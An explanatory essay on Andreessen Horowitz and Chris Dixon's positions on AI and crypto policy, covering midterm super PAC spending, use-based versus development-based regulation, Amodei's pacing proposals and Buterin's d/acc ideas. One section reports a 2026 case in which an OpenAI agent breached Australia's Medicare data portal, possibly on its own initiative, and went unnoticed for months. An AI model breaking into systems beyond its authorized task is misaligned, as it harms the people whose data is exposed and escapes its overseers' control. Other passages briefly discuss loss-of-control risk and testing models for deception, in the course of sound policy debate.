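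The firm tends to present this as a contest between small companies and large ones. Its chief legal officer blamed Big Tech for bad policy in *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech* (Ramaswamy). Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) reported that many investors feared a ban would give Anthropic and OpenAI more power. But Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia also signed the July letter, and Amazon had joined them in the August version that Microsoft (2026) published. These large companies, like a16z, took the side that suited their business. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Amazon rents out the computers.

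Anthropic did not ask for a ban either. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. He wanted limits on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. His main disagreement with the signatories is over the tests, because they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and testing before release is meant to catch harms that nobody has demonstrated yet.

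### Fairshake and Leading the Future

Along with Coinbase and Ripple, a16z has been among the largest donors to Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily against Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and a critic of crypto, and claimed credit when he lost. The Democratic donor Ron Conway was so angry about the attack on Brown that he broke with Fairshake.

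Conway returned a year later to help fund Leading the Future, an AI network that a16z launched with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* that the network started with $100 million and shared a spokesman with Fairshake. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the founders personally contributed $25 million each. Neither Moore nor Stan names Dixon as a donor.

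The network's central demand is preemption of state laws, as Stan also explained in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. The alliance with Brockman is awkward for a firm that says its politics are entirely about defending startups, since many investors fear the dominance of companies such as OpenAI. But the firm and Brockman have the same interest on state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

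The networks' most expensive clash was over the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) puts the spending for and against him at $21.3 million, based on federal records. Stan gives more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him, or about $23 million in total, so the two counts probably cover slightly different spending.

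Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept an opponent out of Congress without weakening his cause in that district. The race is poor evidence that spending wins elections, because the side that spent more lost.

### What the money bought in November

Crypto groups spent about $170 million on the midterms and AI groups about $79 million, for a total of roughly $250 million (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Not all of this money supported a16z's side, because the AI figure includes Public First and other groups that wanted stricter rules. In Colorado's 8th district, for instance, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican who lost.

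Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White, writing on 13 November with a few races still uncalled, found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones, including primaries. Her total of 84 wins in 92 races is close to Fairshake's. They disagree about what the record proves, and White has the better case, because a donation to a near-certain winner may earn goodwill but rarely changes who wins.

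Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. It won only one of its four competitive general-election races, a Senate seat in Nebraska. Crypto groups spent $58.6 million on the three it lost, most of it in Ohio, where Brown won a Senate seat two years after Fairshake had taken credit for removing him. Fairshake's losing candidates also included Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, as White (2026) noted in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

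The AI groups mostly stayed away from close races in the fall. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge, who links this to public anger about data centers and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

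Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of the losing Republicans would probably have lost anyway, and these results don't show that the spending backfired. Similarly, Republicans did well nationally in 2024, so Brown may have lost that year even without Fairshake's spending, though Fairshake presented his defeat as its own achievement. Super PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of becoming the next target, and Brown's return gives lawmakers less reason to be afraid.

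### Prospects in the new Congress

The stablecoin law is the safest of the firm's gains, because Trump could veto a repeal after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. A new version of the CLARITY Act, by contrast, would have to start again under Democratic committee chairs, with Brown in the Senate and Steil gone from the House. Crypto companies' best near-term prospect is therefore rulemaking by friendly regulators, whom Congress can question and delay but cannot easily overrule.

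Federal preemption of state AI laws may still happen, but probably with strong federal rules in return, since Democrats have little reason to cancel state laws without them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the variety of state laws to survive the midterms, though a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. a16z could therefore get the single national standard it has asked for, but with rules it dislikes.

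The election matters least for policy on open-weight models. The executive branch can sanction Chinese labs or restrict access to their models without a new law, so the firm's access to the White House may help it more on this issue than its allies in Congress. A broader requirement to test American models before release would probably need legislation, and Democrats could demand it in exchange for supporting preemption.

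## How does Dixon's position differ from AI-risk concerns and safety-focused regulation?

Dixon worries mainly about who will control AI and who will earn money from it. People concerned with AI risk fear that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, either because somebody misuses it or because a system acts against human intentions. Both concerns can be right, but they lead to different views on whether anybody should be able to stop a developer from releasing a model. Releasing a powerful model to everyone weakens the leading AI companies, but nobody can recall the model afterward.

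### Power, misuse and loss of control

Dixon speaks most freely about concentrated power and lost livelihoods. On the day OpenAI released a new image generator in March 2025, he praised it to Cowen and then asked, "what's our plan for graphic designers?" He expected that within two years one person could make a Hollywood movie. He also thought people might soon get all their political news from an AI, so it would matter a great deal who built it and whether they had an agenda.

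He says much less about misuse of AI, and almost nothing about systems that escape human control. He came closest to discussing loss of control when Cowen suggested that AIs might one day create their own crypto tokens. Dixon thought this quite possible and said on Conversations with Tyler that it would depend on "what we allow them to do" and on which systems people connected them to. That is sensible, but it assumes that people will still make those decisions, which those worried about loss of control doubt.

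In the same interview Dixon described an idea he and Andreessen had discussed, an autonomous AI on a blockchain that would invest money like a university endowment and give away some of the returns. He said it was not a serious idea, but that he would be excited to help if someone built it. If such an AI began to do harm, the resistance to outside control that Dixon values in blockchains could make it very hard to stop.

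In his October 2026 essay, Dixon predicts that AI agents will become more autonomous and will trade with one another over networks built for machines. He doesn't discuss safety there, but that doesn't mean he thinks such agents are safe.

### What Dixon has said about regulation

Dixon made his clearest statement in February 2024, when he told Sraders (2024), in *A16z's Chris Dixon on crypto regulation in the UK, open source AI*, "Of course, you need to regulate AI." He wanted the rules to apply "at the application layer" and not at the infrastructure layer. Application-layer rules, or use-based regulation, govern what people do with AI, such as committing fraud or screening job applicants. Infrastructure-layer rules, or development-based regulation, govern how companies train, test and release models.

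Dixon's reason was competition. A startup that takes on Adobe or Google needs a very good open model to build on, and he feared restrictions on such models. He added that venture capital won't be a good business without a level playing field. He accepted regulation in principle but did not say which uses the government should regulate.

A year later, he said the secrecy that labs justified by safety was "also" good for their businesses. He was accusing them of mixed motives, not of inventing the danger. In the same conversation with George and Dixon, he described how unions and publishers had resisted AI, then listed "California's AI bill" as an example of such resistance becoming law. If he meant SB 1047, the comparison is unfair, because that bill was about preventing catastrophes, not protecting jobs.

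George then said that Waymo's self-driving cars were seven to ten times safer than human drivers and had millions of miles of data to prove it. Dixon suggested this could be "the playbook for broader AI adoption". But Waymo needed permits from California before it could test its cars without drivers or sell rides to the public. A robotaxi is an application, so Dixon can praise it without contradicting himself. Still, if evidence of safety should come before wide use for cars, he needs to explain why it should not for the most powerful models.

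In March 2025 Dixon told Cowen that the disputes over AI safety and copyright were too important for the courts to settle, so Congress would settle them. He did not say what Congress should decide about safety.

### Andreessen's and Casado's arguments

Andreessen goes much further. In his June 2023 essay "AI Will Save the World", he argues that AI is software that people build and control, and that a machine has no evolved drives, so it will not decide to kill anyone. He also complains that predictions of doom cannot be tested. He discussed the essay that month in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), where he argued that open markets should shape AI and that fears of existential catastrophe were misplaced.

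The argument about drives doesn't address much of the worry, because a system that neither hates people nor wants power can still do harm by pursuing a task in a way nobody intended. The complaint about testing is less fair than it was in 2023, because researchers can now test whether a model deceives its users or evades restrictions. Andreessen concedes that AI will help criminals, but he answers that most of what they would do with it is already illegal and that governments and companies should use AI for defense.

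Martin Casado, another general partner at a16z, makes a more careful case in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024). He asks policymakers to focus on "marginal risk", meaning a new kind of danger that existing policy cannot handle. Early computer worms were an example because they forced governments and companies to change how they protected computers. He argues that existing rules for computer systems should be enough until research establishes the marginal risks of AI. He points out that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and that far stronger models had since done little to change the threats people face.

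Marginal risk is a useful idea because critics who apply it must compare a model with the tools criminals already have. But Casado does not say how much evidence would justify a new rule, and even if older models were harmless, newer ones with different abilities may not be. He also grants that export restrictions on computer chips have probably helped the United States somewhat. Those restrictions limit what developers can build with, before anybody uses a model, so he does not reject every rule on development. Others associated with the firm have continued to argue for waiting. In July 2026, a16z posted an interview with the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky under the title "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet".

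### Four premises of use-based regulation

The case for regulating only uses depends on the premise that harm arises when somebody uses a model. That is usually true of misuse, and the premise comes naturally to an internet investor because governments punish email fraud without licensing the email standard. But an email standard does only what its designers wrote down, while developers often discover what a model can do after training it. A model could also act against its developer's wishes during training or internal testing, before it had any customers. Rules about uses don't cover the factors on which Amodei argues the risk depends: how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can look inside it, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

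Supporters also assume that existing law can hold people who do harm accountable. It can for many ordinary harms, if someone enforces it. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, and found several that he says exploited legal loopholes or broke the law. One hosted thousands of deepfake models, 96% of which targeted identifiable women. This is a critic's selection of the worst cases, so it is weak evidence about the whole portfolio. But because the firm asks governments to regulate uses of AI, it is fair to ask whether it supports strict rules on uses by its own companies.

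Law also works slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If legislators start writing a rule only after the harm has occurred, they may still be debating it when much stronger models arrive. And no court can adequately compensate people for a catastrophe.

The claim that development rules favor large firms is partly right, because compliance has fixed costs. For example, a $2 million testing program would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 40% to the cost of a $5 million one. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, as SB 1047 did, but that doesn't help startups that rely on large companies' open models. Whether development rules entrench the leading firms therefore depends on the thresholds and the treatment of open models.

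Dixon told Cowen that people can audit open-source AI. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission and check whether it has changed since last month. But nobody can just read billions of parameters, and developers often don't release the training data. An audit after release also comes too late to contain a dangerous ability, because nobody can recall the copies. Regulators could get much of the benefit earlier by having outsiders examine a model before release.

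### An open model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company trains a model that can find serious flaws in the software hospitals use, and wants to release it with open weights. Software makers need 30 days to find and fix the flaws with the model's help, and hospitals need another 60 days to install the fixes.

Under use-based rules, the company can publish the model at once. Security staff then start repairing the software while criminals look for ways in, and hospitals may remain exposed for up to 90 days. Breaking into a hospital's computers is already a crime, but the police would have to find the culprits, who may live in a country that won't extradite them.

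Under development-based rules, the company would have to test the model before releasing it. If the model proved this capable, a regulator could require a 90-day delay during which software makers and hospitals had private access, so the hospitals would have their fixes before the criminals had the model. The company could also train the model to refuse requests for attacks, but anyone who downloaded it could train the refusals away.

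The delay has drawbacks. Small security firms outside the program would have to wait, and somebody would have to choose who got in. A foreign developer might also release an equally good model after 60 days, and hospitals would then still be exposed for up to 30 days. If such a model were already available, the delay would achieve almost nothing. The regulator can use Casado's comparison with existing tools to decide when a delay is worth imposing, but can make that comparison before release only if somebody has tested the model.

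### Who was the user in the Medicare breach?

Blame is harder to assign when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, causes harm than when a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

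If somebody had told the agent to break in, that person would be the responsible user and ordinary hacking laws would apply. If the user had given it a harmless task and it broke in along the way, the user would probably have lacked the intent that those laws usually require. If OpenAI was running the agent itself, it was both developer and user. Rules on use could then apply to the company, but the mistakes to correct would be in how it had trained, tested and contained the agent.

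Use-based regulation could deal with some of this by making whoever deploys an agent liable for what it does, even without intent. Dixon has seen part of the problem, telling Cowen that agents that spend money raise questions about identity checks, money laundering and liability, and that his fund had just backed a startup working on payments for them. But liability helps only when the victim knows about the harm, and here the government took about three months to find out. Requiring developers to report such incidents quickly would have addressed that delay. Testing before release might have prevented the breach.

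The case also weakens the argument for waiting. A minor breach is much less serious than a catastrophe, but an agent breaking into a government system is the kind of evidence Casado asked for, at least if nobody told the agent to do it.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei wants much more than incident reports. He asked for a slower pace of development in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for the most advanced developers with five elements:

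- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without a break. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The government could block training that it judged too risky.

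Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. So he shares some of a16z's optimism and its concern about China.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He had already asked why AI companies needed Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). They don't need it, and Anthropic had delayed some training (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals, whereas a law can bind them all. Sacks also suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the new push for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, *David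 Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

The suspicion about Anthropic's motives is reasonable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. Karpf favors regulation and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported that Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic, warned that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI wanted could create an oligopoly. His warning deserves some weight because he would presumably profit if Anthropic faced less competition, although he backs other technology companies too.

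a16z, as an investor in startups, has interests on the other side. Because both sides stand to gain, their motives can't settle the argument, and the content of the rules matters more. If established labs wrote the tests, or if every small developer had to pass them, the charge of capture would be strong. The speed limit is harder to explain as self-protection. It would apply mainly to the companies with the strongest models, and would stop them from using those models immediately to extend their lead. Smaller competitors would get time to catch up, unless the same limit applied to them.

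### Buterin's combination of the two concerns

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, shares Dixon's fear of centralization and takes AI risk seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly a response to Andreessen's Manifesto, he agreed that technology had done enormous good, but treated AI as an exception because it could become more intelligent than people and might cause human extinction. He was also wary of putting a single company or world body in charge of it. He proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as better vaccines and more secure software. He called this approach "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for defense and decentralization.

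Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the effective accelerationism movement, also fears centralization but draws the opposite conclusion. He argued on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023 that fear of AI could become an excuse for a few institutions to take control of it, and he trusted markets to favor systems that serve people. Markets punish a chatbot that annoys its users but are much less reliable when the harm falls on people who don't use the product, as it did in Australia.

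Buterin has considered rules that Dixon has never endorsed. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he preferred to start with legal liability, including for developers. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need regular signatures from several international bodies to keep running, and these could be published on a blockchain. The signatures would authorize all the chips or none, so the authorities could not shut down one company's chips and leave a rival's running.

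That would be an extraordinary power, and it would be hard to get governments to agree on it or to stop chips from evading it. But the design takes both concerns into account because it could slow AI everywhere without letting anyone choose the winners. Buterin remains welcome at a16z, which in May 2026 posted Buterin, Dew and Pande's *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, a conversation about technology that keeps people safe without taking away their freedom. Dixon could accept much of this without giving up his case against concentrated power, though he would have to allow some rules at the infrastructure layer.
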